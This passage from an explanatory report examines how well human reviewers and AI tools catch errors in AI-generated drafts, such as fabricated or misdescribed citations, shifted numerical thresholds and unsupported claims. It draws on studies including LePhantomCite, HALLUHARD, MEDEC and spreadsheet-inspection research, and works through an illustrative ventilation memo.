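Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested whether AI could do this checking. The Princeton researchers built LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 short legal texts containing 1,107 known citation errors of five types. For 1,000 of the texts, they took excerpts from briefs that lawyers filed in US appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of the excerpts. The other 300 are statements of a case's main holding that language models produced for an earlier study. The researchers checked all 300 by hand and found only 42 correct.

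They then gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, tools for searching the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. It could also open an opinion and search the text. They tested it on 390 of the 1,300 texts, with a limit of 30 steps for each.

| Type of error | How it entered the texts | Number in full set | Share GPT-5 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | Researchers changed the volume, law report or page to an implausible value | 158 | 100% |
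| Case name mismatch | Researchers swapped in the name or reference of another real case | 189 | 97.1% |
| Misrepresented content | A model altered what the case stood for, or had misstated it in the earlier study | 416 | 84.0% |
| Misquotation | A model replaced one or two quoted words with synonyms | 167 | 82.6% |
| Wrong page | Researchers changed the page number given for the passage | 177 | 18.2% |

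In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a summary of the work, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson explain why the rates differ. A database lookup is enough to expose a non-existent citation or a mismatched case name, but the checker needs the opinion itself to find misrepresented content, a misquotation or a wrong page. Searches inside opinions made up 46.6% of GPT-5's actions but only 16.4% of those of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model that found only a third of the misquotations.

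The low figure for wrong pages is due more to reviewers' lack of access to official page numbers than to lack of ability. These numbers come from commercial publishers, and free databases often leave them out. The *Henson* citation has the same problem. Guy's motion cited page 5 of the version in Westlaw, a subscription database, but the free copy has the court's own page numbers. A reader of the free copy can confirm that the quotation is false, but can't tell what is on Westlaw's page 5.

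These rates are all for software, and the study did not measure how many of the same errors human reviewers would find. A lawyer with a Westlaw subscription could check a page number in a minute or two, but a tired lawyer might well miss a synonym swapped into a quotation. The planted misquotations also differ from the false quotations in Guy's motion because they keep the meaning of the original. Newer models would probably do better than GPT-5, but stronger reasoning can't supply page numbers that the database lacks.

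GPT-5 also raised many false alarms. Liu and colleagues report its recall, which is the detection rate, as 82.8%, and its precision, the share of its flags that were right, as 47.6%. A common way to combine the two is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For GPT-5 this gives 60.5%, well below the detection rate, because more than half of the flags were wrong. Ordinary briefs contain fewer errors than a test set made for this purpose, so an even larger share of the flags there would probably be wrong.

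The 82.8% may be a little high because the scoring counts flags that match an error, and two flags can match the same error. Weighting the rates for the five types by how common each type is in the full set gives about 78%.

The study reports false-alarm rates for one difficult group, 129 genuine citations that could not be found in CourtListener. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 24% of them. Qwen3.5-27B flagged 65.9%, apparently because it treated absence from the database as proof of fabrication.

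Some apparent false alarms turned out to be mistakes by the lawyers who wrote the original briefs, and the researchers added them to their answer key. One brief quoted the Supreme Court as writing "so theoretical and broad" where the court had written "so abstract and sweeping", and cited page 67 instead of page 68. The lawyers and their colleagues had presumably read the brief before filing it but missed the errors, which fits Volokh's point that misquotation is an old problem.

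### Suitable sources, invented details

Outside legal questions, models often cite a suitable source and then add details that it does not contain. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 950 opening questions about law, research, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by two further questions. Except in programming, the models had to cite a source for every factual claim, and an AI judge looked for the source and read it, in full where possible. The judge recorded separately whether the source existed as described and whether it supported the claim.

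One model generated the claim that SimpleQA, a set of test questions for AI systems, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper is real and does introduce SimpleQA. But questions in SimpleQA had to have answers that would not change over time, so the claim is close to the opposite of the truth. A reviewer who knew SimpleQA only by name would have no reason to doubt the claim.

Web search helped much more with finding real sources than with describing them correctly. On the research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 gave a false or incorrect reference for 38.6% of claims without search and 7.0% with it. The share of its claims that the cited source did not fully support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, the rate of reference errors fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the rate of content errors fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Many research papers are PDFs, which the models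 could not open from the search results.

By these figures, an existence check would miss most faulty claims, and it would miss a larger share when the model has search, because search leaves fewer invented references to catch. With search, 29.6% of Opus 4.5's claims failed on reference, content or both. Subtracting the 7.0% with a bad reference leaves about 23% that cited a real source correctly but misdescribed it. So roughly three quarters of the faulty claims would have passed an existence check, compared with just over half without search. For GPT-5.2, the share rose from 63% without search to 88% with it.

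A claim failed if its source supported most but not all of it, so the rates include small overstatements as well as serious errors. The AI judge's rulings on content matched the agreed view of two human annotators 87.9% of the time. Both models date from late 2025, and current ones may do better. The questions were also deliberately hard, and half of the research questions came from little-cited papers.

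The human annotators' work gives some idea of how long a proper support check takes. Two postgraduates spent around ten hours extracting and checking just over 120 claims from ten answers, or about five minutes a claim, because they had to understand the papers first. At the same pace, a reviewer would need more than three hours for a report with 40 cited claims. Users seldom open cited sources, so few are likely to spend that long checking them.

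### When reading the source is not enough

Checking whether a source supports a claim often takes only careful reading. Anyone can compare a quotation with the original, or see that regulation 6 contains no examination interval. The reviewer needs expertise when the words in the source seem to support the claim but their meaning depends on the conventions of a field.

A reader of a court opinion has to separate the holding from background, the parties' arguments and remarks that were not necessary to the decision. This is easy to get wrong in *Henson*. Beeler quotes at length from a Supreme Court decision, *Riley v. California*, on how much private information a phone holds. *Riley* is a Fourth Amendment case about police searches, so a non-lawyer who looked it up might think it supported Guy's argument. But Beeler notes that *Riley* was a criminal case and uses only its observations about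 privacy, to help decide whether a request in a civil case was proportionate. A lawyer would see the difference quickly, and would also check whether later courts had overruled the decision, which CourtListener does not record.

Scientific papers raise a similar difficulty. A draft might cite a study that found less sick leave in well-ventilated offices as evidence that better ventilation reduces sick leave. A careful reader could confirm that the draft reports the numbers correctly, but someone trained in research methods would ask whether those offices were also newer or had younger staff. If the researchers only compared offices, without changing the ventilation, the study shows that ventilation and sick leave are related but not that one affects the other.

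A reasonable reviewer without this training can still look for warning signs. Researchers usually discuss a study's limits near the end of the paper, and a judge may state what the decision leaves open, as Beeler did. If the draft's claim is broader or more confident than the source's, the reviewer can narrow the wording or ask a specialist. If the source contains no such warning, the reviewer may not realise there is anything to ask.

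### Paywalls and missing access

Reviewers can't check whether a source supports a claim if they can't open the source. US court opinions are in the public domain, but Liu and colleagues note that the federal courts' system charges by the page and that commercial databases charge up to $100 for a search. CourtListener is free, but searches there did not find about one in ten of the 27,949 citations that the researchers extracted from the briefs. Checking is easier in Canada, where a free database, CanLII, covers courts across the country. One tribunal remarked that "a simple search on CanLII" would show whether a case existed.

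A reviewer who can see only part of a source may wrongly think that the check is complete. Catalogues and search results usually show a title and date, and often an abstract, even when the full text costs money. These details can confirm that the source exists and is on the right subject, which is all that the lawyers in *Pennantia* checked for their quotations. Fan and colleagues suggest that models get the contents of papers wrong more often than the titles because titles appear all over the web, while the finer details appear only in the full text. If so, a reviewer stopped by a paywall cannot check the parts of the source that a model is most likely to have got wrong.

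When CourtListener did not have a 1996 decision, GPT-5 found the reference in a court document on a law school's website, which confirmed that the decision existed. It recorded the reference as verified and the content as pending. Human reviewers would also benefit from recording the two separately, because a single tick beside a citation doesn't show whether anyone has read the source.

A reviewer without access can ask the drafter for a copy with the relevant passage marked, try a library or write to the authors. If none of this works before the deadline, the remaining options are to remove the claim or tell readers that nobody has checked it. The official could settle line (b) because British legislation is free online. British technical standards usually cost money, so if the memo had cited one on ventilation, the official might have seen only its title and a short summary.

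## Numerical errors

Line (c) of the ventilation memo cites no source, but the official can check it without one. It states that a fan moving 1,200 cubic metres of air an hour gives six air changes an hour in a room of 20 by 10 by 4 metres. One air change replaces a volume of air equal to the whole room, so

air changes per hour = airflow per hour / room volume

The room holds 20 × 10 × 4 = 800 cubic metres, so a fan moving 1,200 cubic metres an hour gives 1,200 / 800 = 1.5 air changes an hour, a quarter of the six stated in the memo. Six would take a fan moving 4,800 cubic metres an hour. Anyone who knows what an air change is can work this out in a minute.

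The wrong answer, six, seems to come from dividing the airflow of 1,200 cubic metres per hour by the room's floor area of 200 square metres. That gives a speed in metres per hour, so writing the units beside the numbers would have exposed the error.

The official may never think to calculate it, though, because six air changes an hour is an unremarkable figure for a workshop. Someone who judges the sentence by how it sounds may well find the false six more believable than the true 1.5.

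### Which check finds which error

A false number can get into a draft in several ways, and a check that catches one kind of error can completely miss another. The examples below are all invented variations on the workshop memo.

| Kind of error | Example | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Figure copied wrongly | The fan's data sheet gives 1,020 cubic metres an hour and the memo gives 1,200 | Comparison with the source |
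| Arithmetic slip | The memo multiplies 20 × 10 × 4 and gets 600 | Recalculation |
| Wrong unit or denominator | The memo divides the airflow by the floor area | Writing out the units, or an order-of-magnitude estimate |
| Shifted threshold | The memo gives 16 months for an examination that the law requires every 14 | Comparison with the current rule, or an expert who remembers it |
| Invented statistic | "43% of the 59 workshops inspected had no fan" | A search for the source, then the underlying data |
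| Correct calculation on a wrong input | The memo uses a ceiling height of 4 metres, but the ceiling is 5 metres high | A new measurement |

A reviewer can sometimes spot a wrongly copied figure without the source, because the draft gives the correct figure elsewhere. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tests AI reviewers on research papers with planted errors. In one example, the abstract or introduction reports a 2.5-fold speed-up while the results still report the original 2.25. A reader who compares the two can tell that one is wrong, but not which. Another planted error adds "p = 0.08" to a claim that a method does significantly better. To recognise this error, the reader needs to know that researchers usually call a result significant only when p is below 0.05.

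Recalculation can't show whether the inputs and their units are correct. If the fan's data sheet gave its airflow as 1,200 litres a second, the fan would move 4,320 cubic metres an hour and the room would get 5.4 air changes. The memo's six would then be only slightly too high, and its main mistake would be the unit. The official has to check the data sheet to find out which unit is correct.

An order-of-magnitude estimate is a rough calculation of how large the answer should be. The fan in line (c) moves somewhat more than one roomful of air an hour, so six air changes an hour can't be right. Estimates work well for catching a misplaced decimal point or a confusion of grams with kilograms, but they help less with percentages. If the share of workshops without a fan rises from 4% to 6%, the increase can be described as two percentage points or as 50%, and a reviewer who sees only "rose by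 50%" can't tell how many workshops that means.

Reviewers can also detect some invented statistics with arithmetic. For example, no whole number of workshops out of 59 gives 43%, because 25 would be 42.4% and 26 would be 44.1%. An invented 42% would pass this test, so the official would have to ask for the inspection records to check it.

If the calculation is right but an input is wrong, the official cannot detect the error from the memo alone. Suppose that line (c) correctly gives 1.5 air changes for a ceiling height of 4 metres, but the ceiling is really 5 metres high. The room then holds 1,000 cubic metres and gets only 1.2 air changes, a fifth less than the memo states. Recalculating from the memo's figures will still give 1.5. If the wrong height came from a surveyor's notes, the memo will match the notes too. Someone would have to measure the workshop ceiling again to find the error,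 and nothing in the memo gives the official a reason to request that.

### Shifted thresholds in cardiology answers

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, an audit of AI answers about European heart guidelines, shows how common shifted numbers can be. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, answered 160 questions without access to the guidelines, and a cheaper model then checked each claim against guideline passages. The researchers merged repeated flags of the same claim, and a practising internist confirmed 59 of the flagged claims as hallucinations.

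In 25 of the 59 rows (42.4%), the error was a wrong or shifted numerical threshold, dose or boundary. Only six rows (10.2%) contained fabricated attributions, which cited part of a guideline for content that isn't there. The other 28 misstated how strongly the guideline recommends something, how it grades the recommendation or which patients it covers. The instructions to GPT-5.4 probably affected these shares, because they included a request to be specific about thresholds but no request for references. A tool that has to cite a source for every sentence would have more opportunities to fabricate attributions.

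The 59 rows also include only errors that the automated checker had flagged. To look for errors it had missed, the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without knowing the checker's verdicts, and found five wrong. Two gave the threshold for an atrial high-rate episode (a burst of fast heart rhythm recorded by an implanted device) as 175 beats a minute instead of the guideline's 170. A third wrongly excluded 130 from a blood pressure target. None of the five was an outright invention. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, with a plausible range of 0.7% to 6.7%. This estimate is rough because it relies on one expert's review of 100 claims.

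The researchers describe the typical failure as drift, in which the model reproduces a value from an older guideline, or a threshold that belongs to a neighbouring rule or patient group. They suggest that a checker built to compare numbers and the wording of recommendations would have caught four of the five errors. A reviewer with no medical training could also notice the difference between 175 and 170 with the right page of the guideline open. Finding that page may be harder for a layperson than reading it.

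Correcting a number can introduce a new error. Of the 49 genuine errors left in the audit's final answers, 17 came from the correction step, in which GPT-5.4 rewrote claims that the checker had rejected, some of which had been right. A reviewer who changes a figure should therefore take the new one directly from the source and reread the sentence.

### Why a near miss is harder to notice than an absurd figure

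Almost any reader would notice the error if an answer put the threshold at 1,750 beats a minute, because no heart beats that fast. A threshold of 175 contradicts nothing that most readers know, and even a cardiologist relying on memory might miss it. A reader who can estimate the true value to within a factor of two can catch figures that are less than half or more than double it, but 175 is only 3% above the correct figure of 170.

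A wrong number may also be hard to catch because any string of digits makes a valid number, just as some misspellings make another word. According to *Thinking is Bad* (2008), a review of human error research, proofreaders catch only about 70% of those misspellings, such as "love" for "live", compared with about 85% to 95% of misspellings that are not words, such as "ther" for "there". In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), which looked at AI text more generally, participants rated genuine content as the most truthful, minor hallucinations next and major ones last.

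The size of a numerical error is a poor guide to the harm it can do. A draft that overstates a city's population by 3% will probably mislead nobody. But if a heart-rate threshold is wrong by about the same percentage, a clinician who applies it will misclassify every patient whose episodes run between 170 and 175 beats a minute.

### How often people recalculate

People may be less inclined to check an AI's calculations than its summaries of sources, even though calculations are often quicker to check. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an experiment in which Boston University researchers warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then had them use it for such tasks. Students who had read the warning about summaries were significantly more likely to check them.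 The warning had no significant effect on checking of the mathematics problems, which remained rare.

Some of the students said they already trusted AI's mathematical abilities before the study. Others blamed the time limits, which the researchers had set to imitate real deadlines. Chi B. Vu, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "awareness alone isn't enough". A non-significant result doesn't rule out a small effect, but the students' trust in AI is a believable explanation. People have used calculators all their lives and rarely seen one make a mistake, so they may trust a chatbot in the same way. Many AI tools now run a program for their calculations, which makes arithmetic errors less likely, but the result will still be wrong if the model sets up the wrong calculation, such as dividing by the floor area when it shouldn't.

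In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave school students in Estonia math puzzles along with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. The students adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. A text explaining how ChatGPT works and where it fails did not lower this rate.

People describe themselves as more careful than this. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of university students endorsed verifying AI output, and one described checking calculations and counts by hand after finding errors. But a reviewer who recalculates only after something looks wrong will miss most figures that are slightly off.

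People who do pay attention to the mathematics can do fairly well. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates to judge whether AI answers to competition-style problems were correct. Half the answers were wrong, so guessing would score 50%. The students had about three minutes per problem and no calculator or scratch paper. They judged 83.6% of the answers correctly when they saw only the answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the AI's explanation. The difference is about four judgements in the whole study, so it could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the explanations helped.

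Conditions favoured the students, who had passed a test to take part, knew that their only task was to judge answers, and earned more if they judged well. An official reading a ten-page memo has no such prompt to stop and check line (c). The explanations may also have made some wrong answers more convincing. Zhu and colleagues found signs of this when they used AI judges instead of people. Training a small model on human preferences made errors in its explanations harder for the judges to detect, perhaps because its wrong answers then read as smoothly as its right ones. So for a simple calculation, the official would do better to work out the answer before reading the memo's reasoning.

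### What spreadsheet inspection found before chatbots

Researchers were measuring how well people find numerical errors long before chatbots were widely used. They usually gave participants a spreadsheet with planted errors and asked them to inspect every cell. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) counts nine such experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total, who found 60% of the errors on average. Detection rates varied widely between errors. Of 14 errors of varying complexity, three had detection rates below 10%, and half had rates below 40%.

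Planted errors might be easier or harder to find than the ones people make naturally. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) addressed this by using errors that people had made while building spreadsheets. The inspectors didn't know whether their spreadsheet contained any errors. They found 54 of 97 (56%), close to the rate for planted errors. Two checking programs of the time found almost none.

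The 2016 review describes an experiment in which 45% of the errors people made were errors of logic (such as a formula that calculates the wrong thing), 31% were omissions and 23% were mechanical slips (such as typing mistakes). An inspector who only compares the typed figures with their source would catch some of the mechanical slips and miss most of the other errors.

*Thinking is Bad* reports that people write 95% to 98% of their spreadsheet formulas correctly. At 97%, a spreadsheet with 100 formulas would contain three wrong ones on average. If errors occur independently, the chance that it has none is 0.97^100, or about 5%. An inspector who finds 60% of the errors would miss one or two, and one wrong formula can make the final total wrong. A group that checks the spreadsheet cell by cell finds more of the errors, about 80% according to *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), but the process is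 exhausting and expensive.

Software has improved a great deal since the 2010 study. *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025) tested 20 AI models on a spreadsheet with 12 planted errors. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12, while the weakest models found four. The test used only one fairly simple spreadsheet, and the scores don't count correct cells that a model wrongly flagged. Errors are harder to find in longer documents. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found 60% of 90 errors planted in research papers, including 66.7% of those in mathematics and formulas, its best category. The same checker raised 316 flags on 60 published AI papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 as real mistakes, more than four per paper. Most were minor, but the papers' authors had missed them before publication.

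### Reviewing an AI data analysis

AI tools now write spreadsheet formulas as well as the text around them. In *TableTalk* (2025), people who built spreadsheets with an AI assistant did very little testing, and evaluators later found errors in the formulas. Many users can't read a formula, so they would struggle to test it and have to rely on the tool's description of what it did.

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) gave ten marketing and sales professionals eight AI analyses of a television company's sales. Each included a plain-language account of the method and results but no code. A note on every task warned that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best reviewers earned a bonus. The researchers focused on flaws in approach rather than coding errors. In one task, the AI had to find out how far sales would rise if the company chose the best price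 between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Reviewers could catch this without statistics by comparing the answer with the question, but five of the ten missed the error.

The ten reviewers caught none of the flaws consistently, and each missed some that could have led to bad decisions. Their marketing knowledge helped less than one might expect. Most failed to notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays. Some also raised false alarms. One manager thought a predictive model should have more data for testing than for training, which is the reverse of normal practice.

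Another analysis reported a mean squared error of about 134 million for its sales forecasts. This measure averages the squares of the forecasting errors, so it is in squared units and means little to most readers. A chief marketing officer in the study complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results", a fair objection to the number as reported. The square root of that number, about 11,600, is in the same units as sales, so a reviewer could compare it with a typical sales figure to judge whether the forecasts were any good.

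Virk and Liu then ran a second survey with new AI responses that set out the method in numbered steps. Eight of nine reviewers now noticed that the AI had tested only one price. When each step also came with two alternative methods, only four of nine noticed, perhaps because the alternatives were technical and distracted the reviewers. These groups are very small, and numbered steps made little difference to how often reviewers detected other flaws.

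Visible steps can help reviewers even though Zhu and colleagues found that explanations didn't. Their students could judge most answers without assistance, whereas the marketing professionals had no other way to learn what the AI had done. If the memo gives only a result, the official's position is closer to that of the professionals. If line (c) had shown its working, 1,200 / 200 = 6, the official could have asked what the 200 was.

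## Plausible claims without a source, and what domain expertise catches

Line (d) of the ventilation memo says that inspectors usually accept natural ventilation in rooms like this workshop. The claim sounds reasonable and may well be true, but it cites no regulation, report or figure that the official could check.

### False, unsupported and uncheckable claims

A claim is false if it conflicts with the facts. It is unsupported if the draft gives no adequate evidence for it, and uncheckable for a particular reviewer if that reviewer can't find evidence either way. A claim can have one of these faults without the others. "Warm air rises" is unsupported in a memo that cites nothing for it, but it is true, and a reviewer can confirm it in any physics textbook. The figure of six air changes in line (c) was false, and the official could show that with a short calculation.

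Wording alone can make a claim uncheckable. Under the scoring instructions in *VEX-Bench* (2026), a test of how hard AI-written misinformation is to verify, a claim is checkable only if it is factual and available evidence could refute it. Opinion and vague rhetoric don't qualify, so nobody could refute a memo that called natural ventilation "a sensible choice". Other claims are precise, but only a witness could confirm them.

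Fact-checkers often use three verdicts, which *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) defines as supported, refuted and not enough evidence. A checker can easily confuse the last two and count a gap in the evidence as an error. To prevent this, *LLMpedia* (2026), a project in which language models write encyclopedia articles from memory, instructs its AI checker never to treat a claim as refuted by evidence that doesn't mention it. If an article gives a founding date of 1850, a source that gives 1920 refutes it, but a source that gives no founding date is not enough evidence to judge it.

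Claims that can be neither confirmed nor refuted can make up a large share of a text. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a later paper on the project, describes an audit of 20,092 claims about 2,010 subjects. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims that the checker confirmed fell from 94% to 56%, while the share it refuted stayed below 2%. More than 40% of the claims about the most obscure subjects were therefore neither confirmed nor refuted. The researchers conclude that the model does not state more falsehoods about obscure subjects, and that outside sources simply don't cover what it has learned. This seems too generous, because an invented detail about a subject that no source covers will also count as unverifiable. Kalai and colleagues' argument about birthdays suggests that models make most of their errors on such rarely mentioned facts.

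Checkers can also disagree about what counts as support. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) used two automated checkers on 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, an AI search tool that draws on Reddit comments. One checker found 28.8% of the claims unsupported and the other 11.0%, but only 8.7% were unsupported according to both. Both found the highest rate in answers about finance, so the ranking of subjects is probably more reliable than either total.

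### What a search can do for line (d)

The official first asks the colleague who ran the AI tool where the sentence came from. If the colleague doesn't know, the official can split the claim into questions that a search might answer: which inspectors, which rooms, what they accept and how often.

A reviewer could check line (d) against the code of practice that accompanies the 1992 regulations. The code accepts that windows or other openings give enough ventilation in many workplaces, and calls for mechanical systems where necessary. That makes line (d) more believable, but the code covers what employers should provide, not what inspectors do. Britain's safety regulator also publishes its enforcement notices, some of which may concern poor ventilation. The register leaves out visits that ended without a notice, so it doesn't show whether twelve notices came from visits to 50 workshops or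 5,000.

A search could have refuted the claim, for example by finding official guidance that every workshop needs a fan. Failing to find such guidance is weak evidence for the claim. Seeing the same sentence on several websites would add little, since the sites may have copied it from one another or from a chatbot.

The official therefore can't confirm the word "usually", but can replace the original sentence with a narrower one that has a source. The code of practice accepts windows as sufficient in many workplaces, and whether they are enough depends on the room and the work done there.

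### Readers with only plausibility to go on

A busy official might skip the search and judge line (d) only by whether it sounds right. *Fakes of Varying Shades*, a 2024 experiment, shows how poorly that can work. Its 419 participants in the United States, who had no special training, each read 18 answers to general questions and rated their accuracy from 1 to 5. Six answers were genuine, six contained minor hallucinations and six contained major ones. The researchers had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, write all three versions. For the colour of the sun seen from space, the genuine answer was white, the minor hallucination was pale violet, and the major one was neon green, which space agencies had supposedly kept secret.

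Participants judged 72.3% of the genuine answers correctly, but only 52.9% of the major hallucinations and 28.6% of the minor ones. Their average ratings were 3.99 for genuine answers, 2.43 for major hallucinations and 3.21 for minor ones, so they weren't guessing blindly. But the average rating for minor hallucinations was still on the "accurate" side of the scale. Half the participants saw a warning that answers might contain inaccurate information. The warning raised detection of major hallucinations from 48.4% to 57.4% and of minor ones from 25.3% to 31.8%, without significantly changing the ratings of genuine answers.

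When asked why they had judged content to be hallucinated, 70.6% of participants mentioned unverifiable claims, 58% logical errors and 57.5% a lack of common sense. A claim like line (d) contains no logical error and fits common sense, so only the missing source could prompt suspicion. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the researchers asked an old model to invent falsehoods on purpose. The median participant also spent under 16 minutes on the whole survey. A professional reviewer would probably take longer, but a newer model's accidental errors may also be less obviously false than a violet sun.

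### What a ventilation engineer would notice

The memo doesn't mention windows, but a ventilation engineer reading line (d) would first consider where the openings are, because natural ventilation relies on wind and temperature differences. A common design rule is that windows on one side ventilate a room to a depth of about twice the ceiling height, while openings on opposite sides can ventilate about five times that height. With a 4-metre ceiling, that gives 8 metres and 20 metres. The workshop is 10 metres wide, so windows along one long wall would leave the far side short of fresh air, but openings in both long walls should be enough.

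The engineer would also know what is normal in workshops and what a memo about one should cover. Open windows may be fine for people assembling furniture, but welding or spraying usually calls for equipment that extracts fumes at the source. An engineer would therefore find a claim about "such rooms" incomplete if it included the dimensions but not the type of work. The official could have asked about the work too, but had no reason to think of it.

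Martin-Boyle and colleagues collected similar examples from scientists who judged AI answers about their own research papers. A scientist who knew the mechanism could see that the answer about diffractive optics described earlier left out diffraction. In another answer, the AI tool expanded "BVI noise" as "Boundary Value Problem". BVI stands for blade vortex interaction, and the discussion based on the wrong expansion used the wrong kind of sound source.

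Another scientist relied on knowing what is normal to spot a contradiction the tool had missed. The question concerned the benefits of a safety system during "nominal operation", but the system only engages in a crash, which no engineer would call nominal.

Expertise also helped scientists see what was missing. One answer about the testing of a microphone array was accurate in what it covered, but left out the main shake-down test, from which the team had learned most of its lessons. A language-technology specialist who reviewed the same material noted that important information was missing, but didn't notice that the answer had mixed up the order of the tests. Another answer correctly listed four measurements of microphone performance but omitted the calibration settings. The experts considered that misleading because the results mean little without the settings.

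### Ten scientists and their own papers

These examples come from a study in two phases. In the first, Martin-Boyle and colleagues used 68 questions and answers to build a list of 20 error patterns. In the second, ten other scientists at NASA's Langley Research Center, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, each chose three of their own papers and wrote 12 questions about them. Mixtral 8x7B, a small open model, answered the questions using passages that a search program had retrieved from the papers. In a two-hour session, each scientist did the free review described earlier while thinking aloud, then repeated it with the checklist of 34 questions about particular types of error.

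The table gives the number of scientists who identified some of the errors in each round.

| Error in the AI answers | Free review | With the inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Right concept, wrong details | 8 | 2 |
| Main point missing | 8 | 1 |
| Question misunderstood | 8 | 1 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Fabricated citation details | 1 | 8 |

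All ten scientists noted misinterpretations unprompted. The second round seems to have recorded only what they had not already raised, which would explain the zero in the next column. The pattern is reversed for fabricated citation details.

These figures count scientists and are not detection rates. Nobody planted a known number of errors, and each scientist read different answers. A scientist who spotted one misinterpretation and missed five would count the same in the table as one who spotted all six. The study therefore shows which errors the scientists looked for without being prompted, but not what share of misinterpretations they caught.

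The ten scientists looked for errors in the science. They all compared the answers with their papers and checked numbers, figures and equations closely, but only one set out to check the citations. The researchers suggest that the scientists didn't know AI tools invent citation details, and that checking those details takes too long in a timed session.

In the first phase, one answer cited page 13 of a ten-page article and another cited table 19 of a paper with four tables. An official with no scientific training could have found both fabrications by opening the papers. A specialist's approval of a draft therefore does not replace the checks a generalist can do, and the two reviewers are likely to miss different things.

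The experts in this experiment were unusually well placed to catch errors because they judged texts about their own work, which few reviewers ever do. The model was also weak by current standards, and its frequent misinterpretations may have been easier to notice than those of a better model.

### Two doctors checking clinical notes

To measure how many errors experts catch, researchers need to know how many are present. For *MEDEC*, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) assembled 3,848 clinical texts, each either correct or containing a single planted error. They made most of the texts from medical exam questions by writing a right or wrong answer into the patient's story. The other 488 are real hospital notes. Medical students planted an error in 244 of these notes, and each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note.

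Two doctors then read 569 of the 925 test texts and judged whether each contained an error. On the exam-based texts, one doctor was right 81% of the time and the other 69%. On the hospital notes they scored 76% and 77%, and overall 80% and 72%. About half the test texts contained an error, so a doctor who flagged every text would have scored 51%.

The next table shows the share of flawed texts that each doctor flagged, by type of error.

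| Type of error | Texts in full test set | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 174 | 83% | 72% |
| Management (the next step in care) | 168 | 83% | 69% |
| Treatment | 58 | 72% | 73% |
| Drug choice | 57 | 80% | 82% |
| Organism causing the illness | 18 | 73% | 43% |

The doctors' detection rates differed most for errors about organisms, but those rates come from a handful of texts. For each of the other error types, each doctor caught between 69% and 83% of the errors and so missed between a sixth and a third.

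It is also easier to tell that a text contains an error than to locate it. On the hospital notes, the first doctor's accuracy fell from 76% to 42% when the task was to identify the faulty sentence. Since every planted error contradicted other parts of the note, the doctor may sometimes have chosen a correct sentence that the error contradicted.

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of false alarms. If the doctors' texts had the same mix of errors as the full test set, the first doctor found about 81% of errors and wrongly flagged about 22% of correct texts. The second found about 71% and wrongly flagged about 28%. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, flagged 95% of the flawed texts, but its overall accuracy of 67% implies that it also flagged about 62% of the correct ones. On d′, the measure of sensitivity introduced earlier, o1-preview scores about 1.4, between the doctors'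 scores of about 1.7 and 1.1, but it flags texts much more readily than they do. Ben Abacha and colleagues conclude that the doctors outperformed the models, but they base this on overall accuracy rather than d′.

The results don't transfer directly to AI drafts, because people chose the errors and planted them in texts not written by AI. *MedErrBench* (2026) criticises MEDEC for covering one language and too few types of error. MEDEC also tests only wrong content, and *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes its errors as the mirror image of omissions.

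### Where expertise falls short

One MEDEC text describes a 50-year-old woman with fatigue, heartburn and pale skin, and gives a stool test for hidden blood as the next step. According to the answer key, she should have been referred for an endoscopy, a camera examination of the digestive tract. The first doctor objected instead to the lack of follow-up after an earlier cervical biopsy, and the second passed the text as correct. A stool test is reasonable for such a patient, so it didn't look out of place.

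People can overlook an error even when they know the correct fact. *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* (Cantor and Marsh, 2017) gives the example of readers who see nothing wrong with a reference to the Atlantic as the largest ocean, but later show that they know it is the Pacific. The illusion is named after the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. The correct name is Noah, but both are figures from the early Bible, so the wrong name fits the story well enough for readers to miss it. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* recounts that in the original experiments, people answered 52.3% of such questions as if nothing were wrong, even though they had the knowledge and had been warned that some questions might be distorted. When they had to mark a statement true or false, and the wrong name came first, they still missed 26.5%.

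An expert's expectations can make this worse. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* describes how a familiar checkmate holds chess players' attention and suggests that the same tendency may help explain why radiologists who find one abnormality sometimes overlook another. An engineer who has found the wrong air-change figure in line (c) could similarly read line (d) with less care.

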